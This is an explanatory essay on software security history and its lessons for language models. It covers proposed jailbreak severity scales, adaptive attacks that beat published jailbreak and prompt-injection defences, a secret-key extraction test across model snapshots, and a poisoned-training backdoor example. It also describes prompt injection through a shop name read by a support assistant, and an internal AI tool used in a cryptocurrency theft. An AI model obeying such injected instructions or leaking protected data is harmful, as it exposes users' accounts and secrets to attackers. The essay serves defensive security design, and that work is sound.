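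Even identifying the jailbreak was difficult. On the day of the directive, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the government's decision. CNAS mentions jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies. With an identifier, both sides could at least have been sure they were arguing about the same technique.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

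Shortly after Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, where misuse would have severe consequences.
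- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A published jailbreak gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets 0.

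The sum determines one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous it is.

Graders may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. For example, a clumsy technique that works only once might get a low level even if the model's answer reveals a critical and previously unknown vulnerability in software that millions of companies use, so the graders can raise it. They can also raise it if the developer has no quick remedy, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another. This rule prevents a developer from calculating a high level and then finding reasons to lower it, but it doesn't prevent the developer from giving low scores on the four axes in the first place.

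### Log4Shell on both scales

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and it had found the vulnerability before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a serious rating, because it would have given attackers something new and extremely valuable. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner detects that vulnerability. The rating falls to CJS-0 even though the model has done the same thing.

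Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10.0 because it measures how easy an unpatched copy of Log4j is to attack, which hasn't changed since 2021. One of the optional adjustments would reduce the score to 9.5 because an official patch exists. CJS instead measures how much worse off the world is because one model's safeguards failed, so it depends on what attackers can get elsewhere.

If graders accept Anthropic's tests of other models, they would probably rate the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline CJS-0. That rating may be right. But Anthropic drafted the scale just after the dispute over that jailbreak, and its defence had relied on the one axis that can settle a grade by itself.

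A moving baseline can also hide a growing danger. Suppose three developers release models that, once jailbroken, can find vulnerabilities no earlier tool could. If each developer treats its rivals' models as tools that attackers already have, all three jailbreaks score zero, although attackers have gained a great deal. A better rule would include a rival's model in the baseline only if it gives the same help without a jailbreak, or if its weights are public, so nobody can withdraw it.

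### Who should do the grading

CNAS had published its own criteria on 26 June, four days before Anthropic outlined its scale. The two overlap considerably:

| What the graders judge | Cyber Jailbreak Severity | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the new help is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests it works for | Breadth, within cyberattacks | Universality, across all subjects |
| Whether it works in long conversations or for agents | No separate axis | Depth |
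| How hard the technique is to apply | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
| How many people can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer is less worrying than one that keeps an agent working on a cyberattack for hours. But CNAS offers no formula, while Anthropic's scale has levels and a rule for assigning them.

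The more important difference is that CNAS wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency to do the grading. They would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity. The response could then range from a patch to cutting off public access. Had this process existed in June, officials would have tested other models before issuing the directive instead of leaving Anthropic to do it afterwards.

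Developers currently grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by rules they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers have a reason to understate severity, since companies like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. A jailbreak that one developer puts in its top category might hardly interest another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave still support CJS as a start and want similar scales for other catastrophic risks.

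Software vendors score their own vulnerabilities too, and more often now that NIST has cut back its scoring. But anyone who reads a published advisory can answer the eight CVSS questions and challenge the vendor's score. Outsiders can rarely do this for a jailbreak, because the developer has good reason to keep the prompt secret. Independent graders who can see the secret details therefore matter more for jailbreaks than for ordinary vulnerabilities.

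Resilient Cyber proposes moving the work to a body such as OWASP, which is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The article's author is a founding member of that project. The article also notes that CJS doesn't account for where a model is deployed. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot but an emergency in an agent that controls a company's servers. CVSS has the same gap, and its history suggests that few deployers will fill it themselves.

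Several competing scales already exist. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 40% of the score on how many of the tested vendors and models a jailbreak affects, 30% on how many subjects it works for and 30% on the output. A jailbreak therefore scores higher if it works on every company's models, whereas CJS treats a jailbreak as less severe if other models offer the same help. Either view is defensible, but a government that received both scores for one jailbreak could be badly misled.

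Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment in November 2026. A common industry scale would stop each developer from inventing its own. It would not by itself answer Barton-Cooper and Gleave's objection, because the Forum's members are the companies whose models are graded.

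### Databases of AI flaws and incidents

Two public databases record AI failures that CVE leaves out. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, numbers each incident and collects news reports about it. One entry covers a New York lawyer whose 2023 court filing cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) records flaws in models and datasets, whether or not they have caused an incident. It sorts the flaws into security, ethics and performance, so it can include a model's tendency to complete sentences with gender stereotypes.

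These databases collect cases that would otherwise be scattered across newspapers and research papers. A developer can look up how similar systems have failed, and a researcher can refer to a case by number. But neither database has anything like CVE's hundreds of numbering authorities, and developers rarely add their own failures. Researchers also cannot calculate a failure rate from the AI Incident Database, because it relies heavily on news reports and does not record how often people used a system without trouble.

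The entries are also hard to act on. A CVE record for Quillbill lists the vulnerable versions, so a shop can check its own copy and install the patch. But another lawyer can't tell from the record of the lawyer's invented cases whether today's ChatGPT is safe to use for research. A developer can change a hosted model's safeguards without changing its name, so even an accurate entry may be out of date within weeks. To keep entries useful, the developer would have to announce each change, and somebody would have to repeat the tests and record the date and result.

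## What academic research contributed

University researchers have often been the ones to repeat old tests and publish the results. Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison began crashing programs by feeding them random characters in 1988 and was still running the same test in 2020. University researchers also developed many of software security's design rules and defences, although these sometimes took decades to reach ordinary users.

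### Eight principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder offered the design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* as a fallback, because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. Testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems and had succeeded every time. The principles came from experience, and some of the ideas were already a decade old. Smith (2012) examined which of the principles designers still followed.

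| Principle | Meaning | Status in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small enough to inspect | Largely abandoned |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule permits it | In use |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | Largely abandoned |
| Open design | Don't rely on keeping the design secret | In use |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys, which different people can hold | In use |
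| Least privilege | Give programs and users only the rights they need | In use |
| Least common mechanism | Let users share as little machinery as possible | In use |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use correctly | Largely abandoned |

Smith explains that simplicity has no market, because companies sell new versions by adding features. He thinks least common mechanism survives mainly because computers became cheap enough that people no longer had to share them. His verdict on complete mediation seems too harsh, because he is considering networks where a firewall, a spam filter and an antivirus program each inspect only part of the traffic. A single program can still check every request, and Quillbill leaked invoices because it did not do so.

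"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems," published in 1975, set out eight design principles, including least privilege, which means giving each program and user only the rights they need. Most of the eight were included in the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's standard for secure computers, which first appeared in 1983. Least privilege took much longer to reach home users. Most of them kept using Windows with full administrator's rights, so any malicious program they opened had those rights too. Windows Vista changed this in January 2007, 31 years after the paper, with User Account Control, which runs programs with ordinary rights and asks before giving them more. Unix users had a similar command, sudo, much earlier.

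### Random testing

One stormy night, a researcher in Miller's group was working from home over a telephone line, and noise kept adding stray characters to his commands. He expected error messages, but some programs crashed. Miller set random testing as a class project in the autumn of 1988, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

Testers can use fuzzing without knowing how the target program works. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), Miller, Fredriksen and So describe using one program to produce random characters and a script to feed them to each target. The script then looks for the file that Unix leaves after a crash and saves it with the input that caused the crash. Only crashes and hangs count as failures, so the test misses wrong answers.

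"An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities" (1990) reported the results of running 88 programs, including editors, compilers and mail software, on random input. On the six versions of Unix that were tested fully, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. One bug came from the same programming practice that had let the Morris worm in through the finger service.

The group published its tools, inputs, results and suggested repairs, but in 1995 it found some of the same bugs still in place. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025), a course chapter, collects the failure rates from four studies:

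| System | 1990 | 1995 | 2006 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP-UX | 33% | 18% | – | – |
| AIX | 24% | 20% | – | – |
| Linux | – | 9% | – | 12% |
| macOS | – | – | 7% | 16% |
| FreeBSD | – | – | – | 19% |

The rise on Linux, from 5 failures in 55 programs to 9 in 74, could easily be chance. The rise on macOS is harder to attribute to chance, though the group tested a different set of programs. The simplest form of a 30-year-old test still crashed at least one program in nine.

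Modern fuzzers are much better than the original because they detect when an input reaches code that earlier inputs missed, then make further variations on that input. Other tools catch memory errors that don't cause a crash. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (December 2016) offered important open-source projects a free service that runs these tools continuously. In an early trial, the service found a buffer overflow in FreeType, a library that displays text on over a billion devices, a few hours after a programmer introduced the bug. The maintainer fixed it the same day. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service had helped fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects.

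A fuzzer can only test code that its inputs reach. In December 2024, a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media library that OSS-Fuzz had tested for seven years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains that GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which covered about 19% of its code, whereas the encryption library OpenSSL had 139.

### Control-flow integrity

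Many attacks, including the classic buffer overflow, make a program jump to an address its author never intended. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) proposed working out the legitimate jumps in advance and blocking all others. The paper's tool labels each place the program may jump to. Before each jump whose destination is calculated while the program runs, the tool adds a check that the destination has the right label.

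Their example is a sorting routine that calls one of two comparison functions, "less than" or "greater than", both labeled 17. If an attacker overwrites the stored address of the comparison function with the address of code that launches other programs, the routine checks for a 17 there, doesn't find it, and stops.

The checks slowed test programs by 16% on average and 45% in the worst case. They would have prevented most of the real attacks the researchers examined. The exceptions, such as the Nimda worm, tricked programs into launching something dangerous by a route the programs' own code allowed.

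Microsoft brought a version of control-flow integrity, called Control Flow Guard, to ordinary computers with an update to Windows 8.1 in November 2014, according to Trend Micro's *An In-depth Look at Control Flow Guard Technology in Windows 10*. It covered less than the 2005 design. According to Microsoft, it checks calls through stored addresses, and protection for return addresses came later with hardware support. Elsewhere adoption is patchy. Becker, Hollick and Classen (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity in Practice*, found a large gap between research and the systems people use. Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity*, partly blame a lack of instructions for developers.

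### From paper to product

| Result | Published | In ordinary products | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | September 1975 | Windows Vista, January 2007 | 31 years |
| Random testing | December 1990 | OSS-Fuzz, December 2016 | 26 years |
| Control-flow integrity | November 2005 | Windows 8.1 update, November 2014 | 9 years |

Three cases are too few to show that lags are getting shorter, and other end dates would be defensible. Google, for example, was fuzzing its Chrome browser before it offered the service to others. But the differences in lag make sense. Least privilege required thousands of software companies to change programs that assumed administrator rights. Fuzzing required a lot of computing power and somebody to connect each program to the fuzzer. Control-flow integrity required changes mainly to one company's compiler and operating system. Two of the paper's four authors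 already worked for that company, and their prototype ran on Windows programs without the source code.

### What let researchers build on earlier work

Miller's group could repeat its study because the targets were programs that anyone with the right computer could run. Old versions did not change, so an input that crashed a program in 1990 would crash the same version again. The group's program could also regenerate a "random" input stream from its starting number.

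Attack code was public too. Abadi and colleagues examined whether their defence would stop real worms and a published attack on a flaw in how Windows displayed pictures. They measured how much it slowed a standard set of programs, so they could compare it with other defences. Their checks added 45% to the running time of a chess program in that set, while an earlier system had added more than 100%.

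They also assumed a strong attacker who could change anything in the program's data memory at any time. They considered a weaker variant that would keep its labels secret, but rejected it because a lucky or knowledgeable attacker would eventually get through. That decision follows the principle of open design, which Smith traces to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century writer on cryptography. Kerckhoffs held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The principle matters for research because a defence that depends on a secret design stops working once somebody publishes the design.

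### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

Research on language models does not yet meet these conditions reliably. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined all 72 papers centred on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half studied the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest used models for tasks such as finding vulnerabilities. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, and every paper had at least one.

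| Pitfall | Papers affected, including likely cases | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper does not identify the exact model | 62 (86%) | 0 |
| The model may have seen the test data in training | 47 (65%) | 10 |
| The paper extends its results to models it did not test | 34 (47%) | 5 |
| Inputs are too long for the model, which sees only part | 24 (33%) | 10 |
| Prompts are vague or not adapted to each model | 23 (32%) | 5 |
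| The model may rely on irrelevant features | 22 (31%) | 2 |
| Nobody checked internet training data for tampering | 20 (28%) | 0 |
| A language model labelled the data without a proper check | 15 (21%) | 9 |
| The training data came from other language models | At least 10 (14%) | 0 |

The most common pitfall, and the easiest to avoid, is failing to specify which version of a model was tested. A name such as GPT-4 can refer to several versions, called snapshots, that behave differently. To measure the effect, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key, told them to protect it, and made 1,000 attempts per snapshot to extract it. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 4.6% of attempts, and the next leaked it in 16.1%, more than three times as often. A result reported only for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could therefore come from either snapshot.

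Open models have a similar problem, because people shrink them by storing each weight in fewer bits. One compressed version of the coding model CodeLlama leaked the key in 70% of attempts, compared with 18% for the full version. Compressing Llama 2 in the same way reduced leaks from 6% to 2%. Because compression can make leaks more or less frequent, researchers have to report which version they tested.

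The second pitfall may be less serious than the 65% figure makes it seem, because 27 of the 47 cases in the table are only "likely". Evertz and colleagues also asked seven models to complete 100 notes written by programmers, taken from a well-known public collection of vulnerabilities. None of the models completed any, so these models, at least, had probably not memorised that collection. However, when the team trained a model to detect vulnerabilities, leaking a fifth of the test data into its training raised its score by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

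### Defences that face only old attacks

Until recently, many researchers tested new defences for language models against attacks collected beforehand. A filter that blocks 99% of a published list of jailbreaks may recognise only the jailbreaks on that list. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack after each failure.

In 2025, a team that included researchers from several AI companies designed attacks tailored to a dozen published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences' designers had mostly reported that very few attacks got through, but the new attacks beat most of the defences most of the time. Researchers had already seen this happen with image classifiers several years earlier, so the field had been slow to apply its own results.

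Kerckhoffs's principle is hard to apply to these defences because most have no key. The owner of a stolen password can replace it in a minute without changing the rest of the system, but if attackers work out what a classifier fails to detect, the developer has to retrain it. Keeping the classifier's details secret can still delay attackers, but a researcher measuring a defence's strength should assume that attackers will eventually learn how it works.

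Testing has improved since. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent both cover adaptive attacks. But there is still no agreed minimum effort that testers should put into breaking a defence, and people who test their own have little reason to keep trying until it breaks. It would be better to publish the defence in a form that others can run, and to pay or credit whoever breaks it.

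### Closed models, money and chance

A university can do this easily with an open model, since a downloaded file never changes. The strongest models are often available only through their developers' interfaces. Developers update these models, sometimes announcing the change only in a line of a changelog, and eventually withdraw old versions. A researcher who wants to repeat a test from two years ago, as Miller's group repeated tests from decades ago, may find that the model is no longer available. Testing an open model instead leads to the third pitfall if the researcher then draws conclusions about a closed one.

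Cost is another obstacle. Miller's study began as a class project, but the search that found the 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD cost up to $20,000 for one model and one operating system. Comparing five models on that task might cost a university group $100,000. Terms of use can also prevent such research.

Because a model's outputs vary randomly, a test can only measure how often it fails, and measuring rare failures takes many attempts. In the secret key test, the difference between the two snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo is far too large to be due to chance. But two later snapshots of GPT-4o leaked the key once and twice in 1,000 attempts (0.1% and 0.2%), which is too small a difference to show that either is safer.

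Researchers also have advantages that Miller lacked. They can post a paper online the day they finish it, and anyone can download benchmarks such as AgentDojo and start testing. AI companies hire many of the people who find flaws, which can remove the wait between publishing research and using it in a product. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, had run part of Anthropic's two-stage classifier on a month of real traffic before they published it.

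Researchers outside the companies may wait longer. Piao and colleagues cite a team that told several providers of commercial language systems about an attack that uses invisible characters. The team received little response, and most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time. Hiring critics also has a drawback, because they may no longer be free to publish everything they find.

### Principles for language models

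The field already has useful design principles for dealing with prompt injection, most of them from 1975. They apply to the office assistant that forwarded the salary list to a stranger. Under least privilege, the assistant could not send messages while it was only summarising the post. Under fail-safe defaults, it could use only the tools that a rule allowed. CaMeL's interpreter applies complete mediation by checking each action before carrying it out. Asking the manager to approve a message is a form of separation of privilege.

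The principles also help explain why the attack works. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that any mechanism shared between users could pass information between them. The manager and the stranger share the most important mechanism in the system, the model's input. The model also violates economy of mechanism, since nobody can inspect billions of weights line by line. Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violated principle as a sign of possible trouble that designers should review. In this case, that means putting the protection in the software around the model.

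Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed responses to AI systems that find software vulnerabilities. Established secure design practices were the best supported, and responses that themselves relied on language models had been measured the least.

Jailbreaks differ because the user is allowed to talk to the model and the dangerous knowledge is in the weights, so there is no separate object for ordinary software to guard. Researchers have a growing list of attacks and some increasingly good classifiers, but little that helps a designer predict which defenses will work. The most promising candidate for a principle is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, although further training may undo this. Leaving it out applies to the model the military rule of "need to know", which Saltzer and Schroeder gave as an example of least privilege.

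## Security work inside companies

A design principle protects users only if programmers apply it to each product. In 2001 Microsoft had a team working on the security of Windows, but no rule requiring every product to meet security standards. Microsoft created such a rule over the next three years, after a series of worms.

### The Gates memo

In December 2001, three months after the Nimda worm, Michael Howard of Microsoft had two hours to explain vulnerabilities to Bill Gates. He left Gates a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which he had co-written. Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read the book and loved it. Bassill's *The Trustworthy Computing memo arrives* (2002) quotes Gates telling all employees on 15 January 2002 that when new features competed with security, "we need to choose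 security".

A Microsoft spokesman said at the time that the memo was not a response to any particular attack, according to CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* (2002). Ten years later, Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* listed attacks that had led to the memo, including Code Red and Nimda.

The Register suspected that Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing initiative was "another PR smokescreen". Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted it as the company's third security initiative in a year, but considered it more likely to succeed than the other two because it came from the company's leadership.

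In February 2002, 7,000 Microsoft programmers were to stop development for security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*. Product teams then searched the nearly finished Windows Server 2003 for flaws. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) says these "security pushes" disrupted plans and schedules and would have been much harder without support from top management.

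None of this helped customers running older software. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database server, six months after the company had released a patch. In August the Blaster worm spread through a Windows flaw that the company had patched the month before.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

In 2004, Microsoft's leaders authorised a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). It became mandatory for software that handled personal data, ran in organisations or connected to a network. Games for very young children were exempt.

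| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Requirements | The product team gets an adviser from the central security team and sets its security goals |
| Design | The team lists everything an attacker could reach, and models the threats to each component |
| Implementation | Programmers follow coding standards, run automated code scanners and fuzzers, and review each other's code |
| Verification | During beta testing, the team reviews and tests the finished product again, including old code |
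| Release | The central security team carries out a Final Security Review |
| Support | The team repairs reported vulnerabilities and looks for their causes |

A threat model lists what a product must protect, how someone could reach it, what could go wrong and what will prevent it. For Quillbill's invoice page, the team would have listed invoices as something to protect and the web address as a way to reach them. Somebody would then have asked what happens when a customer changes the number in the address. The answer would have led the team to add a check to the code and a test for it.

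Microsoft's security staff considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the SDL. Lipner and Howard acknowledge that bug counts understate its value because they leave out the bugs it prevents. The staff thought less of penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the finished product. If it finds many flaws, an earlier phase has failed, and the team should repeat that phase and fix the flaws.

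The Final Security Review takes place two to six months before the product is finished. Reviewers re-examine bugs that the team dismissed as harmless and check whether vulnerabilities recently found in similar software also affect the product.

### Did the lifecycle work?

Lipner and Howard report fewer serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 in its first year than for Windows 2000. They call firm claims about the SDL "premature", but conclude that Microsoft's experience shows it is effective. Datamation's *Stakes Are High for Vista Security* describes Windows Vista as the first full operating system that Microsoft built under the SDL from the start. Softpedia's *Is Windows Vista Really 50 to 87 more Secure than Windows XP* reports a Microsoft employee's count of 12 security issues in Vista's first six months, compared with 36 for Windows XP.

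That difference is too large to be chance, but the SDL may not explain all of it. Vista also had a lot of new code and ran programs with fewer rights. Few people used it at first, so attackers had less reason to study it. But more researchers were looking for vulnerabilities in 2007 than in 2001, which should have raised Vista's count. Public counts also leave out flaws that attackers keep to themselves. Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Security Development Life Cycle (SDL) Metrics* describes a 2008 dispute about this, and one Microsoft article defended vulnerability counts merely as "the only concrete metric we have".

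The best evidence is probably the web server in Windows Server 2003. Code Red had spread through an earlier version, so researchers and criminals had good reason to examine the new one. In two years Microsoft issued one security bulletin for it, covering a component not installed by default.

### Patch Tuesday, OWASP and BSIMM

In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, which let administrators plan their testing. Other large vendors adopted fixed schedules too. But the fix for a vulnerability discovered just after one release may have to wait for the next, so Microsoft makes exceptions for urgent cases. It learned of a flaw in Internet Explorer 7 on the day of its December 2008 release and published a fix eight days later, according to Dark Reading's *Has Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing Got Us Anywhere?*.

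Smaller companies could not afford a process like Microsoft's. Many relied on OWASP, a volunteer organisation founded in 2001 that offers free guidance on writing secure web applications. It published its first list of the ten most serious risks in 2003. The list leaves out a lot, but a programmer can read it in an afternoon.

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) records what companies do to make their software secure. Its first edition, in 2009, covered nine firms. The fifteenth, Synopsys' *BSIMM15* (2025), covered 121 organisations, and the sixteenth, Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), covered 111. Assessors check which of 128 activities each organisation carries out, so that a company can compare itself with others. The survey doesn't show which activities prevent break-ins. Companies also volunteer for it, and those that do are probably more careful than most.

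### Adding an assistant to Quillbill

Microsoft (2026) extended the SDL to AI in February because, it says, AI systems blur the line between trusted and untrusted input. The new guidance covers threat modelling, visibility into what the system does, protection of its memory, agents' identities and permissions, the release of models, and ways to shut a system down.

To see what this changes in practice, suppose that Quillbill's vendor wants an assistant to answer support emails from its 5,000 shops. The assistant reads the emails, looks up accounts in the customer database and writes replies. It runs on a model that the vendor rents from a developer. The two companies could divide the work like this:

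| Step | Quillbill's vendor (deployer) | Model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Decides what the assistant may read and do | Says what the model is suitable for and how long each version will be available |
| Threat model | Covers the mailbox, the database and the tools | Covers tampering with training data and weights |
| Testing | Tests the whole product | Tests the model's resistance to attack and publishes the results |
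| Release | Approves every change to the model, instructions or tools | Gives notice before changing or withdrawing a version |
| Monitoring | Records what the assistant reads and does | Looks for accounts that misuse the model |
| Response | Cuts off access and tells affected shops | Improves the model or its safeguards and warns other deployers |

The most important requirement is still that no shop may see another shop's data. A few lines of code enforced this in the invoice page. For the assistant, the database tool should enforce it by returning only the account of the shop whose support request is open. If the vendor relied on the assistant's instructions instead, an attacker might get the model to break the rule. Ordinary software should take the shop's number from the shop's login rather than from the sender's address on an email, which anyone can forge.

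Invented answers need a different kind of requirement, because no check in the database can stop the assistant from making up a refund policy. The vendor has to decide how many wrong answers it can tolerate and which subjects, such as refunds and tax, should always go to a person.

Threat modelling carries over well to large language models, but attackers have more ways to reach them. Microsoft's list includes retrieved data, plugins, stored memory and updates to the model itself. For example, a stranger could register a shop whose name is an instruction to the assistant. The name would stay in the vendor's own database, which might count as trusted in an older threat model, until the assistant looked it up.

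The vendor should assume that text like this will sometimes take control of the model, and work out what the attacker could then do. If the assistant can look up any account and email anybody, one hidden line could leak all 5,000 accounts. Letting it look up only the current shop's account and reply only to that shop's registered address would limit the attacker to a copy of their own account.

OWASP's newer lists are useful reminders at this stage, though the vendor can't use them to determine which of its own tools is dangerous. The 2025 list for LLM applications starts with prompt injection and includes excessive agency. The list for agent applications, published in December 2025, starts with hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools, and abusing its identity and privileges.

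Deployers can't prevent some threats themselves. Microsoft gives the example of an attacker who poisons the training data of a login system so that it accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle. A deployer could test the system for months without thinking to try that picture. The developer has to protect the training data, but the deployer can at least avoid using a model to control access.

The assistant needs two kinds of test. The first measures how often attacks on the model succeed. Two free tools help with this. NVIDIA's garak runs a large collection of known attacks, and testers can use Microsoft's PyRIT to build attacks that continue over several messages. Both companies have contributed their tools to the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). A good result is only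 weak evidence that the model will resist new attacks or that its next version will do as well.

In the second kind of test, the vendor replaces the model with a short script that does what an attacker would want. The script requests another shop's account, tries to email a stranger and tries to delete records, and the surrounding software must block every attempt. This is an ordinary regression test that either passes or fails, and a new version of the model can't change the result. Suppose garak fools the model in 30 cases. If the software blocks everything the script tries, those 30 failures are a quality problem, but if the script succeeds, blocking those prompts won't make the assistant safe.

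At release, the vendor can copy Microsoft's independent review, though in a small firm the reviewer may be one colleague who did not build the assistant. Microsoft's timetable is harder to copy because it depended on little changing in the months before release, and the developer of a hosted model may change the model more often than that. Where the developer allows it, the vendor should stay on a fixed version and treat each change as a new release, with both kinds of test. The vendor should also confirm that somebody can switch off the assistant without shutting down customer support.

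Monitoring matters more than it did for the invoice page, because no set of tests covers everything people might write in an email. SiliconANGLE reports that Uber uses a system to reconstruct the chain of events behind agents' actions in more than 200,000 sessions a day. Monitoring on this scale is therefore possible, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the system catches. False alarms are the obvious difficulty. If one session in a thousand set one off, Uber's staff would have 200 a day to investigate, which would take 50 hours at 15 minutes each.

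Quillbill's vendor might get only 100 support emails a day, so an employee could approve or correct every reply for the first few months. The corrections would show which kinds of question the assistant can answer alone. The vendor should also keep a record of each email, the accounts the assistant looked up and the reply. These records contain customer data, so they need protection too.

Suppose a shop complains that a reply contained another shop's phone number. The vendor may not be able to reproduce the error, so the record is more useful than a second attempt. If the database tool returned the wrong account, the vendor has an ordinary bug to patch. If the number was in an earlier forwarded email, the vendor needs to limit which emails the assistant reads. If the number appears nowhere in the record, the model may have invented it or memorised it in training, which is a problem for the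 model's developer.

While the vendor investigates, it can remove the assistant's access to the database within minutes. This is faster than patching Quillbill, because each shop has to install the patch. Afterwards, the vendor should ask which earlier step should have caught the problem, as Microsoft's support phase requires.

### What companies say they do

Surveys from 2026 suggest that companies are paying more attention to AI, but most of these surveys come from organisations that profit from this attention. Black Duck, for example, which publishes BSIMM, sells security products and calls itself "the leader in AI-powered application security". BriefGlance's *AI and Regulations Redefine Application Security Priorities in BSIMM16 Report* lists a 12% increase in the practice of ranking the risks of code written by language models. The sixteenth BSIMM edition had ten fewer participants than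 the fifteenth, so some of the increase could reflect a change in who took part. The practice also applies to software that a model has helped write, which is a different problem from a product with a model inside it.

The consultancy BCG and GLG, a firm that connects companies with experts, surveyed 302 security chiefs in March 2026. BCG reports that those with seven or more AI security controls saw a "meaningful impact" on threats. But security chiefs are unlikely to say that controls they paid for were useless, and companies with that many controls may also have better staff and bigger budgets. An independent comparison of break-ins at companies with and without the controls would be much more convincing.

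The market for security services is growing quickly. The UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* cites studies that found 66 AI security providers in 2025 and 111 in 2026. In the same studies, the number of software security providers rose from 960 to 1,141. Some of these firms will be good, but buyers can't easily tell which, for the reason Ross Anderson gave for software in 2001.

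### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. One of Binance's own AI tools played a part in the attack, which Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describe from the company's report:

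1. In June an engineer on the wallet team clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of a common developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had learned what he and his colleagues did.
2. In September a fake employer interviewed a second engineer and had him download a coding test onto his work computer. The test contained malware.
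3. On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of the first engineer and a third one.
4. The first engineer's machine held a token, a stored credential that allowed its holder to deploy software to Binance's servers.
5. Nine days later the attackers logged on to the third engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a program, and sent themselves the contents of several wallets. The first transfers took four minutes.

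Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He said none of the other steps "required a model."

Whether ordinary access control would have been enough to stop the third step depends on how the attackers used the tool, which the public accounts don't explain. If the tool had permission to run commands on employees' computers, least privilege would have stopped the attackers, because a tool limited to its user's rights could not have given the second engineer control of a colleague's machine. This would hold even if the attackers had used prompt injection, as long as ordinary software enforced the limit.

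But perhaps the tool only passed on a message or code that the other engineers, or their assistants, trusted and ran. Those engineers were allowed to run programs on their own machines, so limiting the second engineer's permissions would not have helped. Protection would have required separating colleagues' text from instructions, or running the code where it could do no harm.

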